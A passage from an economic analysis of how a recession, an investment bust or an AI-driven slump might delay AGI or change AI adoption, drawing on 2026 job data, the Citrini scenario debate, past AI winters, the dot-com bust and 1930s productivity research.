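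Those who expect a longer delay stress that labs depend on outside capital to build data centers and to pay skilled people to produce training data. Investors who had just lost money might refuse to fund either beyond what current sales could justify. One suggestion is that an "AI winter", a long period of low funding, would delay AGI from 2030 to 2040. By the second rule, a delay that long would require compute growth to fall to between a fifth and a quarter of its present rate in 2027 and stay there. Growth would fall about that far if spending permanently stopped rising and only the chips improved.

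In the same debate, Kokotajlo said that if AI had not transformed the economy by the end of the decade, progress would at least taper off, and AGI could then take "quite a long time". But he and his colleagues now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, which leaves very little time for a bust to slow progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. If that were right, the chips companies have already ordered would be nearly enough to get there, and a crash next spring would hardly move the date.

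A downturn matters most to people who expect AI to match the average human in the early or middle 2030s, and least to those with the earliest dates. For the first group, a downturn that halved compute growth for two years would delay the date by about a year, or less if AI took over more of the research. If growth never recovered, the delay would be several years, which could easily move a forecast from the 2030s to the 2040s. Past AI progress is little help in choosing between these cases, because compute has grown quickly throughout the period that the models cover.

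## Would a recession slow or speed the use of AI?

A downturn that delays the capability date for average-human AI could still bring the deployment date forward. Labs need more compute to make AI more capable, but firms can use today's models more without further research. Suppose AI can already do 20% of a country's office work well enough, and employers use it for 5% (both figures invented). Use could quadruple even if a slump stopped all progress in the labs.

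AI may come into wide use years after it can match the average human, and a recession can change the length of that gap. Without a recession, AI might match the average human in 2031 and be in wide use by 2039. With one, it might match the average human in 2032 and be in wide use by 2037 if hard times pushed employers to reorganize sooner, or by 2042 if they stopped buying new software.

### Why firms might automate faster

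Reorganizing a business disrupts it, but the firm loses fewer sales to the disruption in a slump, when some of the staff and equipment would have been idle anyway. Managers also have more reason to look for savings when sales are falling. Some firms that never modernize go bankrupt, and newer firms with newer methods take their customers.

US employment data fit this account. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied routine occupations, which follow set procedures, such as assembly work and bookkeeping. Their share of employment has shrunk for about 35 years, and essentially all of the losses happened in economic downturns. The jobs then failed to return, which accounts for the "jobless recoveries" after recent recessions, when output recovered well before employment. The timing alone doesn't prove that machines took the jobs, since recessions always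 hit some routine work hard, especially factory work, but the jobs' failure to return is better evidence.

In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) looked more directly at what employers wanted. They analyzed nearly 100 million online job ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 US metropolitan areas. To measure how badly the 2007–09 recession hit each area, they combined the area's pre-recession mix of industries with each industry's national job losses. This avoids confusing the recession with local changes such as migration. They then compared a hard-hit area, at the 90th percentile of the shock, with a lightly hit one at the 10th.

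| Requirement in job ads | Extra increase in hard-hit areas, 2007 to 2010 | Situation in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 5.4 percentage points | 76% of the increase remained |
| Experience | 5.0 points | 85% remained |
| Cognitive skills | 2.0 points | All remained |
| Computer skills | About 2 points | Still elevated |

About a third of ads listed an education requirement in 2007, so 5.4 points is an increase of 16%. Detroit and Pittsburgh, for example, had similar requirements before the recession, which hit Detroit much harder. By 2015 unemployment in both cities had returned to its earlier level, but Detroit's employers were still asking for more.

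Another team, using a version of the same data, argued that employers raised their requirements only because applicants were plentiful. Hershbein and Kahn disagree, because the firms that raised their requirements by 2010 kept 60–70% of the increase until 2015, when good applicants were no longer easy to find. Firms that invested more in computers and other equipment also raised their requirements more. Businesses in hard-hit areas added about 1.5 more personal computers per employee between 2006 and 2012 than those elsewhere, but a few extreme areas inflate that number, and by 2014 the difference was no longer statistically clear.

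The effect on workers depended on the kind of routine job. In hard-hit areas, layoffs of factory workers and machine operators rose sharply, and employment in those jobs stayed low. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs, which are closest to what AI agents do now, did not decline relative to the same jobs in other areas. They came to require more skill and paid slightly better. A slump could therefore spread AI through offices without eliminating most office jobs. This precedent gets weaker as AI improves, because a personal computer could never do a clerk's whole job, but AI that matches the average human could do most of it.

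Comparing areas also can't show whether the recession increased the use of technology in the country as a whole. Hershbein and Kahn deliberately remove any change that happened everywhere at once. If the recession had cut computer purchases by half in lightly hit areas and by a third in hard-hit ones, the comparison would still have shown a relative increase in the hard-hit areas.

### Why adoption might slow instead

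A firm usually pays for a new technology before it sees any benefit, and in a slump it has less money and less idea of what it will sell next year. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, measured how much this matters. They had data on the share of firms using each of 26 technologies, from tunnel kilns to CT scanners, at various times between 1947 and 2003. Twenty-one of the technologies spread in the UK and five in the US. They defined the speed of adoption as

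speed = yearly change in ln(m / (1 − m))

where m is the share of potential users that have adopted the technology. Adoption is usually fastest at the start, so they allowed for each technology's age. They found that when output per person is 1% below trend, the speed is lower by about 0.037.

Suppose 20% of firms use a technology and its normal speed is 0.40 a year (an invented figure). After two normal years, 36% of firms would use it. If output were 3% below trend in both years, the speed would drop to about 0.29 and only 31% would use it. The delay would be about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of three to ten months.

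Their data on the recession of 2008–09 are thinner but cover technologies more like AI. In the UK, they tracked whether firms had broadband, bought online and sold online. The average speed of adoption fell by 75% during the downturn. Firms already using the internet kept using it, but far fewer started. The speed later recovered to about 10% below its average.

Anzoategui and colleagues also fitted a model of the US economy to estimate how much slower invention and adoption reduced productivity. Between 2005 and 2015, productivity fell about 8 percentage points below its earlier trend, and in the model, slower invention and adoption account for about 6 of those points. Most of the decline before the recession came from poor research results, and most of the decline afterward came from slower adoption. After the recession, the model's stock of technologies that existed but were not yet in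 use reached its highest level of the period studied. If AI followed the same pattern, the gap between the capability date and the deployment date would widen.

They do not expect this after every recession. Output recovered quickly after the 1981–82 recession, largely because of aggressive government spending and interest rate cuts, and productivity suffered no visible damage. After 2008, interest rates were already near zero and households were paying off debts, so the weakness lasted.

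The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a recession can slow adoption in the whole economy while the hardest-hit places change more than the rest. The study of adoption speeds is the better guide to the deployment date, which concerns the whole economy. But most of the technologies it covered were machines that a factory had to buy, whereas firms can rent AI by the month.

### One firm's decision

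Renting AI removes much of the up-front cost, but someone still has to connect an agent to the firm's records, test it and change how the staff work. The firm's decision to use AI also depends on how easily it can replace a worker, what the agent costs to run and whether the firm can borrow.

An example with invented numbers shows how these interact. A small insurance broker has one employee who processes claims and costs $60,000 a year. An AI agent could do the work for $20,000 a year in usage fees, plus $10,000 a year of a colleague's time to check it. Setting it up would cost $50,000, and laying off the employee would cost $20,000. The broker automates only if the savings cover these one-time costs within 24 months.

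Then a slump reduces the number of claims by 30%. The usage fees fall to $14,000 because they depend on how much work the agent does, but the broker can't cut an employee's hours by 30% without renegotiating the job. If credit is tight, the broker wants its money back within 12 months.

| Situation | Yearly saving from AI | Up-front cost | Months to repay | Limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
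| Before the slump | $30,000 | $70,000 | 28 | 24 | Employee |
| Slump, broker has cash | $36,000 | $70,000 | 23 | 24 | AI |
| The same, with a 10% pay cut | $30,000 | $70,000 | 28 | 24 | Employee |
| The same, but AI prices double | $22,000 | $70,000 | 38 | 24 | Employee |
| Slump, credit is tight | $36,000 | $70,000 | 23 | 12 | Employee |
| The same, but AI prices halve | $43,000 | $70,000 | 20 | 12 | Employee |
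| Credit is tight, ready-made agent | $36,000 | $30,000 | 10 | 12 | AI |

The slump alone is barely enough to make the broker automate, and a 10% pay cut would save the job. When credit is tight, the price of AI hardly matters, because the broker would need 17 months to recover its costs even if the agent were free to run. A ready-made agent that costs $10,000 to set up easily passes the stricter test. So in a slump with scarce credit, simple AI tools would probably keep spreading while projects that need months of custom work stall. Large firms with plenty of cash could go ahead with both.

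The broker might also choose neither and spread the remaining claims among other staff. That would look like automation in the employment figures, although no AI was involved.

Running costs matter more for difficult work. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), a strategy note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that the compute a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. Suppose a simple task costs $50 if a person does it and $5 if an AI does. If a person's cost rises in proportion to complexity, a task ten times as complex costs $500 either way, and a person is cheaper for anything more complex. The square is a rough rule, but some advanced uses are already expensive. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year, far more than most office workers earn.

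The cause of a slump therefore affects the use of AI as well as research. In the example, halving the price of compute would move the break-even point from tasks ten times as complex to tasks twenty times as complex. An investment bust could cut the price that much, so firms with cash might automate more even as labs trained fewer new models. A war over Taiwan would move the break-even point the other way. A bust could also raise prices if labs that had been selling below cost lost the investors who covered their losses.

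### Use, hiring and layoffs in 2026

AI has spread since 2023 without a US recession, so nobody has yet observed how one affects firms' use of AI. The evidence from 2026 shows how much AI was changing employment before any recession.

AI's effects on the economy as a whole were small. In March, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). In April, it estimated that over the previous year AI had replaced about 25,000 US jobs a month and added about 9,000 by making workers more productive (AlgeriaTech, *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses*). The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to 192,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% of all US jobs.

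Layoffs that companies themselves blame on AI are fewer. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The two estimates cover different periods, but the large gap between them is not surprising, because firms can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

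Automating a job is often cheaper after the worker quits. If the broker's employee had quit before the slump, the broker would have had no layoff to pay for. The agent would have cost $50,000 and the savings would have repaid that in 20 months, so the broker would have automated in good times. People quit less often in a recession because new jobs are hard to find, so a slump would prevent some of this automation, and firms would have to choose between layoffs and waiting.

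Large companies have less reason to choose layoffs than they once did. Investors used to reward a company that cut staff as part of a strategic reorganization, but Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, reports that its share price now falls. The reason a company gives for layoffs is weak evidence of the real cause. "We are adopting AI" sounds better than "our sales are falling", so companies would probably blame more layoffs on AI in a slump even if AI replaced no additional workers.

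The job market in late 2026 is weak, but the economy is not in recession. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% and describes hiring as stalled. AI is also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend, more than all the layoffs companies have blamed on AI since 2023. An investment bust would put those construction jobs at risk first.

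### A slump that AI causes

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay in which AI's success causes a recession. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. They call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. Share prices dipped the week the essay was published, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it was partly responsible.

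Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarizes the chain of events:

1. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers.
2. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people.
3. Those people had good salaries and now spend much less, so other businesses suffer.
4. Some of them stop paying their mortgages, a $13 trillion market. Software companies with large debts also default, because their customers use AI to write their own programs.

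The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of compute but never reaches ordinary consumers.

A slump caused by AI replacing office workers would have little effect on when AI first matches the average human, because AI would already be able to do most office jobs before the slump began. It would also bring money to the labs, at least at first, since companies would keep buying AI as they laid people off. An investment bust would instead reduce the labs' funding and could delay the date.

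The scenario's speed is hard to believe. Unemployment was 4.28% when Flight (2026) replied in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so reaching 10.2% by June 2028 would have taken about 10 million more unemployed people in 28 months, or 360,000 a month. Goldman's estimate of net job losses to AI was 16,000 a month. Some of the 10 million would lose their jobs to falling demand rather than directly to AI, but the direct losses would have to be large to cause that fall in demand. Unemployment has since edged down and less time remains, so the scenario now requires more than half a million more unemployed people a month.

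Citadel replied, according to Lichtenberg, that a technology can improve itself quickly without firms adopting it quickly. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Replacing office workers in large numbers would also take far more compute, and the extra demand would raise its price until some workers were cheaper than AI. Citadel pointed to a survey in which daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable", and to an 11% rise in job ads for software engineers over a year. Both findings are from early 2026, before the latest agents, so they are better evidence against the essay's claim that jobs were already collapsing than against its forecast for 2028.

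Economists objected most to the claim that job losses would reduce demand. Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) that the new output "has to go somewhere". Brad DeLong, quoted in the newsletter Very Serious, complained that nothing in the memo explains why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. Citadel added that cheaper production lowers prices, which lets consumers buy more, and that owners spend their profits, invest them or pay them in tax.

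Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from wages to profits. If the workers would have spent $90 billion of it and the owners spend only $40 billion on themselves, consumer spending falls by $50 billion. Total demand falls by that much only if nobody invests the extra money the owners save. In Citrini's own story, companies put their savings into more AI, so the money is still spent on chips, electricity and construction, although much of it may go to chip factories abroad or to regions with cheap power. Cowen thinks that if work moves to places with energy and data centers and people don't follow fast enough, other places could decline as the Rust Belt did.

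These replies are persuasive about where the economy would end up but less so about the first year or two. A laid-off manager can miss a mortgage payment within months, while lower prices and new industries take years to arrive. A common example of slow adjustment is Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named this period the "Engels' pause", told the *Financial Times* that the US and UK have been in another one since the early 1970s. If he is right, the comparison is better evidence for a long squeeze on wages than for Citrini's scenario, because consumer demand did not collapse over those fifty years.

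Governments could also respond, usually with lower interest rates and more public spending. *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Smith, 2026) argues that AI probably won't crash the economy and that policymakers know what to do if it does. The usual remedies would suit a slump caused by AI better than one caused by an oil shock, because AI would be pushing prices down and a central bank could cut rates without adding to inflation. High public debt would make it harder to increase spending.

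A Kent Clark Center poll of economists is less conclusive than the individual replies. The Center asked whether an AI productivity boom would reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed (*A New Kind of AI Worry*). Anil Kashyap, one of the Center's economists, thought large organizations would react much more slowly than in the scenario. The question was about share prices, though, and a boom could hurt those firms without causing a recession.

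AI could more easily cause a slump by disappointing investors, as in Krugman's warning about a burst bubble. Investors would only have to change their minds, whereas Citrini's slump requires companies to reorganize most of their office work within about two years. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks high share prices have supported US demand even more than AI spending has, by making households feel richer, and that they are more fragile than that spending.

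### Voters as a brake

Job losses could also slow AI through politics, even if they were too small to cause a recession. In July 2026 a group of economists issued a statement saying that AI could displace workers on a large scale but could also bring major gains in living standards (Fortune, 2026). They called for incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI toward helping workers. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence, who supported the statement, stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the impact are, but voters may act before economists resolve that uncertainty.

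Restrictions on using AI would mainly affect the deployment date. For example, a law might require a person to review every insurance decision. If that raised the broker's yearly checking costs from $10,000 to $30,000, the agent would take more than four years to pay for itself during the slump, and the broker would keep the employee. Such a law could outlast the slump that produced it, because the professions it protected would defend it.

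Restrictions on data centers would affect both dates because they limit the compute available for research and for customers. People who live near a proposed site may object because they expect higher power bills, whatever they think of AI. A ban in one county mostly moves the data center elsewhere, so only many local bans, or a national one, would noticeably slow the leading labs.

A recession would strengthen some of these complaints and weaken others. Higher unemployment would make voters angrier about automation, including voters who had lost their jobs for other reasons, and companies that blamed AI for ordinary cuts would add to that anger. But towns short of work would be more willing to accept a construction project, and an investment bust would mean fewer new data centers competing for electricity. The pressure for restrictions would probably be strongest if employment fell while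 AI companies kept building, because people would face layoffs and rising power bills at the same time.

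## What earlier busts did to new technology

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in the mid-1970s and again from 1987, in periods researchers call AI winters. The name dates from 1984, when two researchers who had lived through the first collapse warned that pessimism in the field could spread to the press, then to funders, and end serious research. People who think a crash would delay AI by a decade often have these winters in mind. Those who expect a short delay point to the dot-com bust of 2000, after which the internet kept spreading, or to the 1930s, when American industry became much more productive during its worst slump.

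### The first AI winter

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded research at British universities, worried that AI was not delivering what researchers had promised. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the main centers, Edinburgh and Sussex, were also asking for money to buy expensive American computers. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, so its doubts predated his criticism.

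Lighthill studied AI for two months and finished in July 1972. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he concluded that no part of the field had produced the "major impact" that had been promised. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities a program must consider multiply as its problem grows. A program that chooses among five moves at each step has about 10 million ten-step plans to compare and 95 trillion twenty-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about four steps further ahead.

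British AI research shrank to a few universities. An overview accompanying the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade. The government renewed its support in 1983 with Alvey, a £350 million computing program that included AI, after Japan announced its own ambitious program.

American funders lost patience too. The government had stopped paying for machine translation after a critical review in 1966, having spent about $20 million. A 1969 law required the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, to fund work with a direct military purpose. In 1974 the agency canceled a $3-million-a-year contract with Carnegie Mellon University, whose speech system understood English only if people spoke the words in a particular order.

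This AI winter began because funders decided that the results did not justify the money, not because of a recession. Lighthill finished his report more than a year before the oil shock of October 1973, and the American decisions of 1966 and 1969 came in years of economic growth. Tight public budgets later in the 1970s may have prolonged it.

The cuts also did less damage than the word "winter" suggests. Large laboratories lost funding, but the historian Thomas Haigh found that membership in the main American special interest group for AI almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill on the BBC, later doubted that the report had done much harm outside Britain.

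### The collapse of 1987

Lighthill had noticed that AI programs worked best when designers gave them detailed human knowledge about one narrow subject. In the 1980s companies turned this into a product, the expert system, which applied rules taken from human specialists. One of these, XCON, configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

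Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed, wiping out an industry worth about half a billion dollars. By then, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run the same programs, and desktop computers were catching up. Expert systems lasted a little longer, but they were expensive to update and made absurd mistakes in unusual cases. DARPA also cut its AI spending.

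Again, the AI industry's cutbacks began before a recession could have caused them. The US economy grew without interruption from late 1982 until July 1990, despite the stock market crash of October 1987. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* headline from July 1990 that reported "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

Most of the companies that made Lisp machines or Lisp software had failed by the early 1990s, and the market never recovered. Interest in AI as a whole was lowest at about the same time, and heavy investment returned only after 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition competitions. But researchers kept working throughout. Techniques from the canceled speech program eventually contributed to commercial products, in a market worth $4 billion by 2001. By one account, a planning program funded by DARPA saved the US military enough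 in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

The ten or twenty years between these booms do not measure how long the bust delayed progress. Neural networks needed far more computing power than any budget could have bought in 1975. If researchers would have had to wait for better computers anyway, the cuts may have delayed progress by only a few years. We can't know, because we can't observe how the field would have developed with generous grants in the 1970s.

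Computers kept improving through both AI winters because banks, offices and households paid for them. Falling computing prices caused the Lisp-machine companies to fail, but also let AI researchers who survived the cuts do more each year with the same grant. Falling prices would help much less today. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by 35% a year, a lab with a fixed budget can buy six times as much computing after six years. At the recent 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute, leading labs get a sixfold increase in about 14 months.

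### The dot-com bust

The dot-com crash is the standard example of a bust that barely slowed the technology. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. They had laid so much fiber-optic cable that, by common estimates, less than 5% of it was carrying traffic when the boom ended.

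Internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash, even though technology shares took 15 years to recover. The number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005, and the proportion of American adults online rose from about half to about two thirds.

Some uses of the internet did suffer a long delay. Webvan, an online grocer with large automated warehouses, went bankrupt in 2001, and ordering groceries online did not become common in the US until well over a decade later. Investors who had lost money on the idea were slow to try it again, and customers may not have been ready the first time.

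The 2001 recession was also short and mild. The study of adoption speeds described earlier found that British firms' adoption of internet technologies slowed by three quarters in the much deeper slump of 2008–09. The dot-com case is therefore better evidence about an investment bust than about a severe recession.

Internet use could grow while telecom spending halved, because companies had already built the expensive part of the network. Connecting another household to a half-empty network costs little, and the glut made long-distance capacity very cheap. The web also didn't need bigger networks every year to become more useful, since each new shop, forum or encyclopedia article improved it at almost no cost to the telecom companies.

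### Why chips are not like fiber

*When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the main objection to applying this history to AI. After the dot-com crash, newcomers bought fiber at bargain prices and could use it for decades. But AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years as better ones appear, and heavy use wears them out. The article cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, who argues that a glut of three-year-old chips wouldn't let newcomers challenge the tech giants, because they could still afford the latest hardware.

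At a 35% annual improvement in chips, a dollar buys roughly 2.5 times (1.35³) as much computing after three years. An owner selling a three-year-old chip would have to cut its price by about 60% to match a new one, and by more if the old chip used more electricity for the same work. By contrast, a strand of fiber laid in 2000 could carry far more data ten years later, because engineers could install better lasers and receivers at each end.

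This objection is strong against the idea that a bust would leave AI with lasting, cheap infrastructure. It is a weaker argument for a long delay, because a lab can get through a two-year slump with chips that don't last for decades. The boom also pays for things that would last much longer than the chips, including buildings, power connections, published research and trained models. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many possible futures, but that much of the local power equipment built for data centers would probably be unnecessary if the centers shut down.

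After a six-year slump, most of today's chips would be obsolete or broken. The labs would have to buy nearly all of their compute again, which telecom companies never had to do with their fiber.

### Technology in the 1930s

The boldest claim that slumps can be good for technology comes from the economic historian Alexander Field. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argued that no comparable period in American history saw faster technological progress than 1929–1941. Field relied mainly on total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra capital and labor do not explain:

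productivity growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labor growth

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Private companies produced much more in 1941 than in 1929 with hardly any more capital or hours of work, so under the formula, nearly all of the increase is due to productivity.

Estimates of productivity growth in the 1930s depend heavily on which years are compared. John Kendrick, who compiled the underlying data, compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower productivity growth than in the 1920s. But in 1937 more than 14% of workers were unemployed, and idle factories make technological progress look slower than it is. Field ended the comparison in 1941, when unemployment was about 10% and the US had done only 2.5% of its 1941–45 military spending.

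*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives three main reasons for the gains. Factories finished replacing belts and shafts with small electric motors. Governments built roads, bridges, dams and airports, which made transport and distribution more efficient. Companies also hired more researchers, and employment in research and development (R&D) rose from 6,274 people in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. During these years DuPont developed nylon and Philo Farnsworth developed television.

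The research figures don't quite prove that companies hired researchers during the collapse, because the count from 1927 to 1933 includes two boom years. Field's 2003 article, however, dates growth of almost the same size to 1929–33. The better evidence is that companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year between 1919 and 1928.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) dispute the record in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, arguing that Kendrick's data, which Field used, undercount the improvement in workers' education. High-school enrollment among 14- to 17-year-olds rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938. If better-educated workers produce more per hour, some of the apparent improvement in technology is actually an improvement in labor. Bakker and colleagues adjusted for this and recalculated capital's contribution.

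| Period | Annual productivity growth, Kendrick's data | Annual productivity growth, Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97% | |
| 1929–41 | 2.27% | 1.86% |
| 1941–48 | 1.51% | |
| 1948–60 | | 1.98% |
| 1960–73 | | 2.21% |

On their figures, the 1950s and 1960s were both better than the 1930s. But growth of 1.86% a year still raises the output from given resources by 25% over 12 years, and it exceeds their average of 1.3% for 1899–1941. Their correction contradicts Field's claim that the 1930s were the best decade of the century, but it supports the more relevant finding that productivity grew quickly through a terrible slump. Field has not conceded the claim about the best decade, and the 2026 article puts growth outside farming at almost 3% a year.

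The decade is also less encouraging for AI because the leading sector slowed while others caught up. Field (2006), in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, found that productivity in manufacturing, which had led the boom of the 1920s, grew only half as fast during the Depression. Much of the remaining productivity growth came from electric utilities, railroads and distribution. For AI, the closer parallel is continued deployment with a later capability date, rather than faster progress at the frontier.

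Governments also replaced some of the missing private investment. The value of streets and highways rose from 6.5% of the value of all private fixed capital in 1929 to 10.7% in 1941. Research also needed less capital than AI development does now, since a chemist at DuPont needed a salary and a laboratory rather than a data center that cost several times as much as the previous year's.

### Research spending in recessions

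Barlevy (2004), in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models*, pointed out that R&D is procyclical, meaning it rises in booms and falls in recessions. This was true even of companies that did not seem short of money. R&D falls in recessions even though, in theory, a recession is as good a time for research as for reorganizing, since a company has fewer sales to lose and the new product may be ready when customers return.

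Barlevy's explanation, published in 2007, is that rivals eventually copy or improve on an invention, so the inventor earns most of the profit in the first few years. Because those years are more profitable in a boom, companies concentrate their research in booms, even when society would gain from doing more of it in recessions.

Lack of credit is the other main explanation. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008) begins with a simple model of a company that divides its money between equipment, which pays off now, and research, which pays off later. Sales will probably recover after a slump, so research loses less of its appeal than equipment does. But a company that depends on lenders can borrow only in proportion to its current earnings.

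Suppose sales are 120 in a good year and 80 in a slump, and there is a 70% chance that next year will be like this one (all three figures invented). With research and equipment equally costly, the model gives these amounts for a company that can borrow freely:

| | Good year | Slump | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 120 | 80 | −33% |
| Research | 108 | 92 | −15% |
| Research per unit of equipment | 0.90 | 1.15 | +28% |

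When the company can borrow in a slump, it does less research, but research makes up a larger share of its investment, rising from 0.90 to 1.15 per unit of equipment. Now suppose lenders set a borrowing limit that the company just reaches in the good year. The limit falls with sales in a slump, and research per unit of equipment drops from 0.90 to 0.60.

Aghion and colleagues tested this on about 13,000 French companies between 1993 and 2004. French banks must report any company that fails to pay its suppliers, and other banks see the report and lend the company less. The researchers treated a company as short of credit if it had missed such a payment in the previous year, as about 7% did each year. Companies with good access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research when sales were weak. This pattern was weaker the shorter of credit a company was. Among companies short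 of credit, research's share of investment fell sharply in recessions and did not rise as much in upturns.

Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France*, found the effect only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets that lenders could seize.

Barlevy found no sign that a company's current cash flow affected how its research responded to the business cycle. But Aghion and colleagues note that the previous year's cash flow did matter in Barlevy's own estimates. Both explanations can be true, since a company may be in a hurry and short of credit at the same time.

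The French study measured only the research spending that companies may record as investment. This measure leaves out most researchers' wages and swings more than total research budgets, so it exaggerates the effect of a recession on research at an ordinary company. It may still be the more relevant measure for an AI lab, because compute makes up so much of the lab's research cost.

These results are another reason to expect a bust to hurt independent labs more than Google DeepMind, whose parent can pay for research with advertising revenue, as DuPont paid for its research with revenue from chemicals. If the French pattern holds, an independent lab that cut its research in a slump would not make up the lost work afterward.

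### How closely these cases resemble AI today

AI now has customers on a large scale, which it lacked in both winters. In 1973 the field depended on grants, so one skeptical mathematician could seriously damage it in a whole country. Companies spent $1 billion on AI in 1985, or about $3 billion in today's money. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year in revenue. Many of today's customers would keep paying through a crash in share prices, as people kept paying for internet access after 2000.

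The costs have grown even more. DARPA's canceled speech contract was worth $3 million a year, and Britain revived its research with £350 million spread over several years. Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 alone. Today's AI revenue would have supported the entire AI research community of 1985 many times over, but it covers only part of that spending. A revival after a long bust would need far more money than any earlier one.

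| Case | Who paid | Did progress depend on spending that multiplied every few years? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the 1970s | Governments | No |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines | Companies and the US military | No |
| The internet after 2000 | Investors and lenders, then customers | No, the network was already built |
| US industry in the 1930s | Companies and governments | No |
| AI in 2026 | Cloud companies, lenders, investors and customers | Yes, at least until recently |

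The last column gives the best reason to expect a bust to delay AI more than the dot-com crash delayed the internet. The strongest counterargument is that AI has begun to contribute to its own research, unlike Lisp machines or fiber-optic cable. If that contribution can replace much of the missing compute, AI would recover faster than the earlier cases suggest. Otherwise, it would recover more slowly than the internet and the 1930s suggest.

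The two AI winters are more useful for understanding why a bust might last than for estimating how long it would last. In both, funders left because the technology had disappointed them, and funding returned when there were better results or fears of a foreign rival. Neither winter is a close precedent for a crash set off by high interest rates while models were still improving. A crash after two years of stagnant models would be much more like 1973 or 1987.

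Four cases are too few to show how often a bust causes a long delay. Even if the technology kept improving in all four, and even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the true chance that a bust stops progress could be as high as 53%. At that rate, progress would still continue through four busts in a row about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The list also favors technologies that eventually succeeded, because nobody studies what busts did to forgotten ones. Lost funding did halt crewed flights to the Moon, which depended on an enormous budget. The US government stopped paying for them in 1972, and nobody walked there again for more than half a century.
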